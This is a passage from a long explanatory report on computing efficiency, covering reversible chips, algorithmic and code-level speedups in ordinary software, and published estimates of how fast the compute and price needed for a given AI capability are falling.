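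In Frank and Edwards's preliminary models, such circuits use up to about 400 times less energy than conventional ones at the same voltage, and about 100 times less than conventional ones running at the voltage that suits them best. At the best point, each switch loses 10⁻¹⁹ joules, less than half of the 61 kT barrier calculated above. These gains appear when each chip runs at very low power, around a hundredth of a watt, and the models leave out the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. By October 2023, the Sandia group had sent one test chip to manufacturing and patented a power supply that recycles the energy, but had tested the supply's design only in simulation.

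Many specialists doubt that reversible computing will become practical. Physicist David Wolpert said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that his field regards logically reversible computation as a non-starter. Cannell objects that noise builds up in a reversible computer. Conventional logic removes noise at every step by dissipating energy, but a reversible machine would have to correct the errors separately, which means erasing bits.

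Cost is another obstacle. Suppose a reversible chip costs as much as an H100, runs at a tenth of the speed and uses a tenth of the energy per operation. Work that costs $30,000 in hardware and $3,000 in electricity on the H100 would then cost $300,000 in hardware and $300 in electricity. The trade could be worthwhile where power is much scarcer than chips, or if manufacturers learned to stack many cheap layers of slow logic in one package.

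## Better algorithms and better code in ordinary software

Programmers can make a program faster on the same chip by finding an algorithm that needs fewer steps, or by rewriting the code so that the chip gets through the same steps sooner. Better code can at most bring a program up to the chip's peak speed, while the gain from a better algorithm is limited only by the fewest steps that the problem allows. Programmers have been doing both for much longer in ordinary software than in AI, so the history of ordinary software gives some idea of how large the gains can be and where they stop.

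### Algorithms that need fewer steps

Suppose a program has to search a list of a million daily price changes for the run of consecutive days with the largest total. The obvious method tries every pair of first and last days and adds up the numbers from one to the other. The number of steps grows with the cube of the list's length, so a million numbers take about 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years at a billion steps a second. A method from 1982 goes through the list only once. For each day, it works out the best total of any run ending on that day, which is either the previous day's best plus the new number, or the new number alone. The largest of these totals is the answer, and finding it takes about a million steps, or a thousandth of a second. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) contrasts this trillionfold gain with the 30,000-fold gain that hardware made over 30 years.

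Few problems have improved that much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed the field. They went through 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, such as cryptography and databases, and listed the problems that the textbooks treated as important. This gave them 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the algorithms for one problem. Using more than 1,137 research papers, they then traced every discovery that made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem in the worst case. For each family they calculated

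yearly improvement = (steps of the first algorithm / steps of the latest)^(1/years) − 1

A family whose step count fell 10,000-fold over 50 years would have improved by 20% a year, even if the whole gain came from a single discovery. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the growth of processor speed from 1978 to 2017:

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
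|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families hardly improved, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In most of these, the first algorithm took exponentially more steps as the problem grew, but a later one didn't.

A better algorithm gives a larger speedup on a larger problem. Going from n² steps to n × log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is 1,000, and about 50,000 when n is a million.

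The survey doesn't give a rate that applies to AI. It covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and training a language model has no exact answer to reach. The first algorithm in a family was also often brute force, so part of the measured gain reflects how bad the first attempt was. The step counts also leave out constant factors, so an algorithm with 1,000 × n steps counts as better than one with n², although it is slower for any list shorter than 1,000. Including the constants barely changed the gains in the 65% of families for which Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the full counts. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because the algorithms that are fastest on paper have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation.

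Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries or turned to approximate methods. In some families, the best known algorithm may already be optimal.

### Proven floors

Sorting is the standard example of a problem with a proven minimum. Suppose a program puts a list in order only by comparing two items at a time. Three items can start in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish only four cases, and the program sometimes needs a third. In general, n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. The program therefore needs at least

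k ≥ log₂(n!)

comparisons in the worst case. For a million items this comes to about 18.5 million.

Bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can take about 500 billion comparisons for the same list. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items, never takes more than 19 million comparisons. Switching to merge sort cuts the worst-case number of comparisons by a factor of about 26,000, but no further discovery can reduce it by more than another 2.5%.

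This floor applies only to sorting by comparison. If the items are people's ages, a program can count how many people have each age and then list the ages in order without comparing them, in about 4 million steps. Such a proof holds for the problem as stated, so a programmer who knows more about the data can sometimes get below the floor by solving an easier problem.

For many problems, nobody knows the minimum number of steps a program needs. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least about n² steps, because the program has to read all 2n² numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps, and the best known algorithms take about n^2.37 in theory. The true minimum could be anywhere from n² to n^2.37.

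### Old solvers on new computers

Worst-case step counts can also miss progress that matters in practice. If one exponential algorithm replaces another, Sherry and Thompson count no improvement, because neither can solve a large problem in the worst case. But real problems are often much easier than the worst case, and programmers have become good at exploiting this.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and the solver has to find values that meet all of them or prove that none exist. Fichte and colleagues found a working computer from 1999 with a 467-megahertz processor, and ran solvers from two periods on it and on a computer from 2019. They used 200 problems and gave the solvers 15 minutes for each. The average numbers of problems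 solved were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software alone added 41 solved problems, and new hardware alone added 27. Using both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. This may be partly because developers write solvers for the machines of their time. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved the most problems on the new computer, but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one.

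Software's lead over hardware is small. If we count the problems that at least one of the three solvers solved, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer tie at 124. The result may also depend on the choice of problems, which had to be small enough for the old computer.

Much of the software gain comes from a change in how solvers handle contradictions. Early solvers guessed the variables' values one at a time and backed up whenever they reached a contradiction. Later ones also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a rule against repeating that combination. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote simple versions of both kinds, without optimizing them for particular hardware. On the 2019 computer, his early type solved 4 of the 200 problems and his later type solved 98.

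Larger speedups come from mathematical programming, which looks for the best plan under a set of constraints. In mixed-integer problems, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that better software alone made solvers for these problems 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. That is an improvement of 76% a year, well ahead of Moore's law.

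Solver companies have a reason to publish large speedup figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a comparison of 21 years of commercial software for linear programming without whole-number constraints. The chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the test and did the analysis. But the test also had a time limit that cut off the slowest runs, which made the old versions look faster than they were.

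In 2022, Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with solvers from 2020, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Citing this study among others, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including the gain from faster computers. At the low end, a factor of 1,000, software contributed a factor of 100 if hardware contributed only a factor of ten. That is far less than the 780,000 claimed for the earlier period. Software progress may have slowed after the 1990s, or the tests may have used different kinds of problems. The speedup built up over decades from many techniques, such as simplifying a problem before solving it and abandoning groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far.

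### The same steps on the same chip

Code can waste most of a chip's speed even when the algorithm stays the same. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that as transistors stop shrinking, software, algorithms and chip architecture are the most promising sources of further speed. Leiserson's 2018 MIT lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, shows how much of that speed can come from code.

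The task is to multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations

The computer has 18 cores (separate processors), each of which can do 16 operations per clock cycle at 2.9 gigahertz. Its peak is about 8.4 × 10¹¹ operations a second, so with this algorithm the job cannot take less than 0.16 seconds. Leiserson started with a simple program in Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, and improved it in nine steps:

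| Version | Time in seconds | Gain from this step | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.79 | 1.7× | 9.2% |
| Blocks within blocks | 1.30 | 1.4× | 12.6% |
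| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

The last version is 53,292 times as fast as the first. It takes less than half a second to do what took the first version six hours, on the same computer and with the same arithmetic.

The first two steps change only the language. Python's interpreter interprets each line every time the program reaches it. A C compiler translates the whole program into the chip's instructions beforehand, and Java translates the parts that run most often while the program runs.

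The next step reorders the program's loops, which changes the order of the arithmetic. A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes, which hold eight neighbouring numbers. The computer stores a matrix row by row, so a program that moves along a row uses all eight, while one that moves down a column may use only one. With its loops in the worst order, the C program takes 3,057 seconds, which is longer than the Java version and 17 times as long as with the best order.

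Using all 18 cores makes the program 18 times as fast if the programmer divides up the outermost of its three nested loops, which gives each core a large piece of work. When Leiserson divided up an inner loop instead, the program took 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as on a single core.

Dividing the work into blocks makes better use of the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. To calculate one row of the result, the program accesses memory 16.8 million times. A square block of 64 × 64 contains as many numbers as a row but takes only about 528,000 accesses, because the program uses each number it fetches to calculate many results. A chip has several caches of different sizes, and nesting smaller blocks inside larger ones makes good use of all of them.

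The last two steps use vector instructions, which each do the same operation on several numbers at once. The compiler normally doesn't use the newest ones because older computers can't run them, so the programmer has to enable them. For the final version, Leiserson chose some of the instructions himself and rearranged the data to suit them.

### Utilisation as a ceiling

The total 53,292-fold speedup depends on how slow the first version was. If Leiserson had started with C, it would have been about 3,000-fold. Programmers can also get most of the gain without tuning the code themselves. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test in which simple Python loops took over two minutes to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. NumPy, a free library of tuned code, took 0.04 seconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster.

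The final version runs at 41.7% of the computer's peak speed, so even perfect code could make it at most 2.4 times as fast on that computer. AI developers already use tuned libraries for their matrix multiplications, so they start near the bottom of the table. Their large training runs reach about 20% utilisation, so better code could make them at most five times as fast on the same hardware.

Old code may not run much faster on a new chip. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, repeated part of the exercise on a newer server with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak speed. The version with blocks within blocks had taken 1.30 seconds on the old server and still took 1.09 on the new one, where it used only 2.7% of the peak. Vector instructions chosen by the compiler raised this to 3.6%. Schardl then wrote the vector code by hand, keeping intermediate results in the processor's fastest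 storage, and reached 57.7%, which made the program 21 times as fast as the 1.09-second version. So some of the gain attributed to better code comes from better hardware, but programmers have to rewrite their programs for each new chip to get it.

Intel's own library reached only 49% on the new server's two processor chips, though it beat Schardl's code on a single chip. If AI training runs went from 20% to Schardl's 57.7%, they would be about three times as fast. That would be hard to achieve, because thousands of chips working together have to exchange data much more than two chips in one server do.

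Only an algorithm with fewer steps can beat the 0.16 seconds. Strassen's algorithm cuts each matrix into quarters and combines them with seven multiplications of quarters instead of the usual eight. Each time a program does this, it saves an eighth of the multiplications but needs more additions. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) reports that algorithms of this type ran more than 15% faster than Intel's library on several cores. That gain is small compared with those in the table, but Intel's library was already well tuned.

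### Amdahl's law

A large gain in one part of a program can mean a small gain for the whole. If a part takes up a share p of the running time and a programmer makes it s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a program can get when only part of it is sped up. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 95 of them multiplying matrices. If the multiplication becomes 10 times as fast, the program takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 seconds, which makes it 6.9 times as fast overall. If the multiplication becomes 53,292 times as fast, as in Leiserson's lecture, the program still takes just over 5 seconds, which makes it almost 20 times as fast. To speed it up further, the programmer has to work on the other 5 seconds, which may be spent on many small, unrelated tasks.

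The law also limits what extra processors can do, because some of the work usually has to happen in sequence. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* applies it to attempts to simulate the brain on computers with huge numbers of processors. If one ten-thousandth of a job has to run on a single processor, a million processors finish it only about 9,900 times as fast as one, and 99% of their capacity goes unused.

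### Why firms left the gains unclaimed

For decades, firms had little reason to tune their code, because a faster chip was always on the way. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson describe how programmers saved time by adapting existing programs to new jobs. A firm that needs software to recognise "yes" and "no", for instance, might use a program that recognises thousands of words. Each such shortcut may cost little, but the costs multiply. If every layer is 80% as efficient as code written for the job, twenty layers have an efficiency of

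0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

and the program is almost 100 times slower than it could be.

This was often sensible. Suppose a program uses an hour of computing a day at $1 an hour, and a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs two weeks to tune it. The work costs $8,000 and saves at most $365 a year, so it takes at least 22 years to pay for itself. But if a company runs the program around the clock on 10,000 such computers, it spends $88 million a year, and cutting that by 1% saves about 100 times the cost of the work in the first year. According to MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, companies such as Google and Amazon already do this work for that reason. AI laboratories spend even more on computing, so their main programs probably contain less waste of this kind than most software.

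The researchers themselves warn against expecting another Moore's law. They write in IEEE Spectrum that speedups may be "sporadic, uneven, and unpredictable", and that a company may learn what the work was worth only after paying for it. MIT CSAIL adds that the gains may be dramatic at first, but that later improvements may be smaller and take a lot of effort.

Tuned code is also harder to maintain and to move to another machine. *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) illustrates this with a matrix multiplication that starts as four lines of C and becomes more specialised as it gets closer to the chip's peak performance. By the end, a reader can no longer understand the code intuitively, so mistakes are harder to spot. Much of this work was too expensive because of the programmers' time it took, and AI systems that tune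 code could make it cheaper.

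## How fast the compute needed to train AI is falling

Sorting a list takes a provable minimum number of operations, but nobody can prove such a minimum for training a language model. Researchers therefore measure software progress by comparing released models. For each model, they need the release date, the training compute and some measure of its ability.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's ability. Frontier progress is the improvement that software brings to the best model a developer can train with a given amount of compute. Catch-up tends to be faster, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. But somebody has to train the larger model first. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) points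 out that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match existing models, but it does not let a developer train a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Fitting a formula to compute and time

One way to measure software progress is to fit a formula that predicts a model's performance from its training resources and its release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The formula is a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and it lets both become more valuable every year:

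L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the researchers fit the other constants to the data. If p is positive, a model with N parameters today performs as well as a larger model would have at the reference date. Likewise, if q is positive, training on D tokens today works as well as training on more tokens would have then. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q. If software doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

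The fit to the real data also gave a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed result falls 2.8-fold a year, which most people round to 3. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which the exponents change over time did almost as well, so the data can't rule out that software saves more on large training runs than on small ones.

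A formula like this has trouble separating compute from software, because both increased over the same years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem with families of models. They first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one ability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

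where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the software. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods and data, so within a generation only compute should make a difference. Three generations with four models each gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, b is whatever part of a model's ability its compute doesn't explain. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The increase in compute that would have had the same effect is

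e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

so the compute for a given ability fell about 6-fold a year. Without any growth in compute, ability would still have risen by 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the 0.55 points by which the best models actually improved.

The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The first generation implies a 5-fold fall a year and the second a 4-fold fall, but the third implies a 20-fold fall. The third generation has a lower k, so in the formula compute explains less of the improvement and software accounts for the rest. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third generation, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

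*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. This horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did compute. In their model, investment in compute also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so the horizon grows in proportion to compute. They calculate that if compute grows only as fast as OpenAI has projected, models will in some cases reach a given horizon years later than if the trend continued, with a delay of seven years for tasks that take a person a month, at 80% reliability. The 3-fold yearly software progress that Anson Ho takes from their paper may therefore not continue if compute stops growing.

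### Lines through the cheapest models

The other method needs no formula for how compute affects ability. A researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and measures how fast the compute fell. Suppose four models reach the score:

| Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Used for the line? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 10²⁴ | Yes, it is the first |
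| July 2023 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No, it needed more than the first |
| January 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| January 2025 | 10²² | Yes |

The exponents of the three models on the line are 24, 23.2 and 22. A straight line fitted to them falls by 1 a year, so the compute needed for this score falls tenfold a year. The researcher repeats this for other scores and takes the median or an average.

With so few points, one inefficiently trained model can change the estimate. If the first developer had wasted most of its compute and used 10²⁵ FLOP, the July 2023 model would count as an improvement and be included in the fit. The fitted line would then fall by about 1.56 orders of magnitude a year, a 36-fold yearly improvement, even though the later models were the same.

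Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used ability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The lines gave improvements from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average using Scher's own weights was almost 60-fold.

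As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so some of the improvement came from using more compute for inference.

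### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Data | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 231 models, text prediction | 2012–2023 | About 3× (halving every 8 months) | Halving every 5 to 14 months (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across the Llama generations |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× for catch-up | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
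| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement from the available estimates | As of early 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

A thousandfold saving in compute takes ten years at 2× a year, just over six years at 3×, three years at 10×, and less than two years at 60×. The older estimate's interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year when researchers recalculated it with updated data, according to Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead researchers.

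Ho's guess is higher than most of the published figures partly because it covers all training, while the older studies mostly cover pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Different methods all suggest rapid progress, which gives Ho some comfort, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the studies use Epoch AI's data and share its gaps. Ho gets a lower estimate, a factor of 2 to 5 a year, from a simpler comparison of two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

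### Why the estimates differ

Many developers don't publish how much compute they use, which can make the lines through the lowest-compute models biased as well as less certain. For example, Scher could not include OpenAI's o1 because it had no reliable compute estimate. It would have been the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly took less compute than Grok 3. If so, Scher's line started too high and fell too steeply.

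Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute to reach its score. About a week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The trend line for that level shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year, although software had not improved that much in a week. Anson Ho gives a more extreme example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

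Wasteful models inflate the average more than the median. When Scher dropped Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer number to use. Because it didn't fall, wasteful models can't explain the whole gap between catch-up estimates and the older figure of 3.

The fitted formulas have a different weakness. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the best software also train the largest models, the formula would attribute some of the software's effect to compute and underestimate software progress. It would overestimate software progress if the best software belonged to laboratories with little compute. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate,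 which Anson Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. A newer model can then match an older one's score without being as useful. This makes software progress look faster than it is, especially in comparisons over several years. Ho doubts the effect is very large, because newer models also do better on other work, but nobody has measured it well.

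The public figures are worst for post-training, in which a developer trains a finished text predictor further to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools. Most compute estimates leave it out, so a model that used a lot of compute in post-training looks more efficient than it is. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth of the compute in most of the models he used, but Grok 4 was an exception. There is also no reliable growth rate for post-training software alone. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3× a year without explaining it. Anson Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gave roughly a 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but that was a single jump rather than a yearly trend.

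These data reliably establish a few-fold improvement a year, but not a faster one. The higher catch-up rates are believable for copying an existing ability, but they are poor evidence of how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

### Compute at the frontier, software below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the progress that all developers share from the methods that individual companies keep to themselves. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They expressed each score y as log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and fitted

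log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The remainder is whatever is peculiar to a single model. With the same compute and the same developer, models from the last nine months of the data had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much. The middles of the two periods are about a year and a half apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates. The gain was not steady, however. Models from the period in between already had log-odds 0.70 higher than the first group, so the whole shared improvement came early.

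Developers differed far more than that. The most efficient companies used their compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers. The figure for DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for cheap training, was only 2.3. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialised models or luck, but it also suggests that developers could save a lot of compute by training all their models as well as their best ones.

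Mertens and colleagues then broke down the improvement in the best model and in the cheapest model to score at least 15%, after correcting for guesses:

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Cheapest model at 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
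| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which is more than enough to account for the whole improvement. Below the frontier, software made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally. With small developers included, the cut was almost 8,000-fold. The researchers conclude that if compute grows more slowly, the best models may improve much more slowly.

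The factor of 5,000 is probably too high. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. The comparison also starts with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. If it started with GPT-4, which took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, compute would have grown about 400-fold. But leaving out the estimated compute figures did not change the general pattern, and even a 400-fold increase is far larger than a 7.5-fold one.

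The study also leaves out reasoning models, which is a more serious limitation. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models in their data to the analysis, frontier progress depended less on scale. GPT-5 also suggests that progress can depend less on scale. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 points higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about a year's worth of frontier progress. So compute was the main source of improvement in the best models up to early 2025, but better training and longer reasoning could also improve them. Longer reasoning moves some of the compute from training to inference.

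### The cost of running a model

Developers rarely publish how many operations a model uses for an answer, so researchers track prices instead. Prices also change when chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, then fitted that cost to the benchmark score and the date. Among the models with the best score for the money, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

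To isolate the effect of software, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition between the companies offering them should push prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they found a software gain of about 3-fold a year. This is an average of very different rates. Before adjusting for hardware, their data on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, showed the price falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had so little data on software engineering that they could not rule out zero progress there.

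Although a given level of performance became cheaper, the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on a single software benchmark.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in the price per token. He combined 21,024 list prices with ability scores from many benchmarks and estimated that the price for a fixed level of ability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. It did not fall measurably between January and July 2026. Nearly all the prices of existing models stayed about the same, and the decline came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price.

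His study also shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect such a rate. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated gaps in ability between them. As a result, with ability scores taken at face value, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%.

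If prices fall 40% a year, as Zhu estimates, a given level of ability becomes about 1.7 times cheaper each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on data going back to 2023. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, whichever model and however many tokens that takes, whereas Zhu averages the price per token across all the models on sale.

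The price per token can fall while the price per task rises. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it writes three times as many, each task costs 1.5 times as much. Scher found that the newer of the two Alibaba models cost more to use, even though it had needed a tenth of the training compute, because its tokens cost about the same and it wrote many more of them.

It is still unclear whether this is happening across the market. Zhu reported a result for the price per task in August 2026 but withdrew it in November because the data did not establish it. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply them to earlier months. The revised estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price per task fell or rose. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at their level, so they cannot confirm or refute the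 13-fold figure.

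## What the savings in AI training consist of

Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold saving in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI that their designs don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million. Ho suggests two explanations. A few inventions may save more compute in larger training runs, so their savings grew as developers built bigger models. Much of the rest may come from better training data.

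### Old parts in a small model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the savings by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer component | Saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87× |
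| A training method that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (the non-linear formula inside a layer) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Less than 1.05× |

These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate results gives a prediction of 3.55 times the compute for a model with four old components, but that model needed only 1.33 times. Old components probably work better with one another than in a modern model, so testing them one at a time overstates the value of each replacement.

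The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that transformers replaced in language modelling. At this small scale the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. For changes that they could not test, they took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is

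7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

By their account, *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a saving of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is about 290 times as much.

### Savings that grow with the training run

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types on the same web text, at various sizes up to 29 million parameters. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

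The advantage grows because the two scaling laws have different exponents. In the revised paper, the excess loss at a training compute of C is

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer. The transformer's advantage turns out to grow in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the transformer. The advantage from the newer components in the table grows little with compute. A transformer with four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

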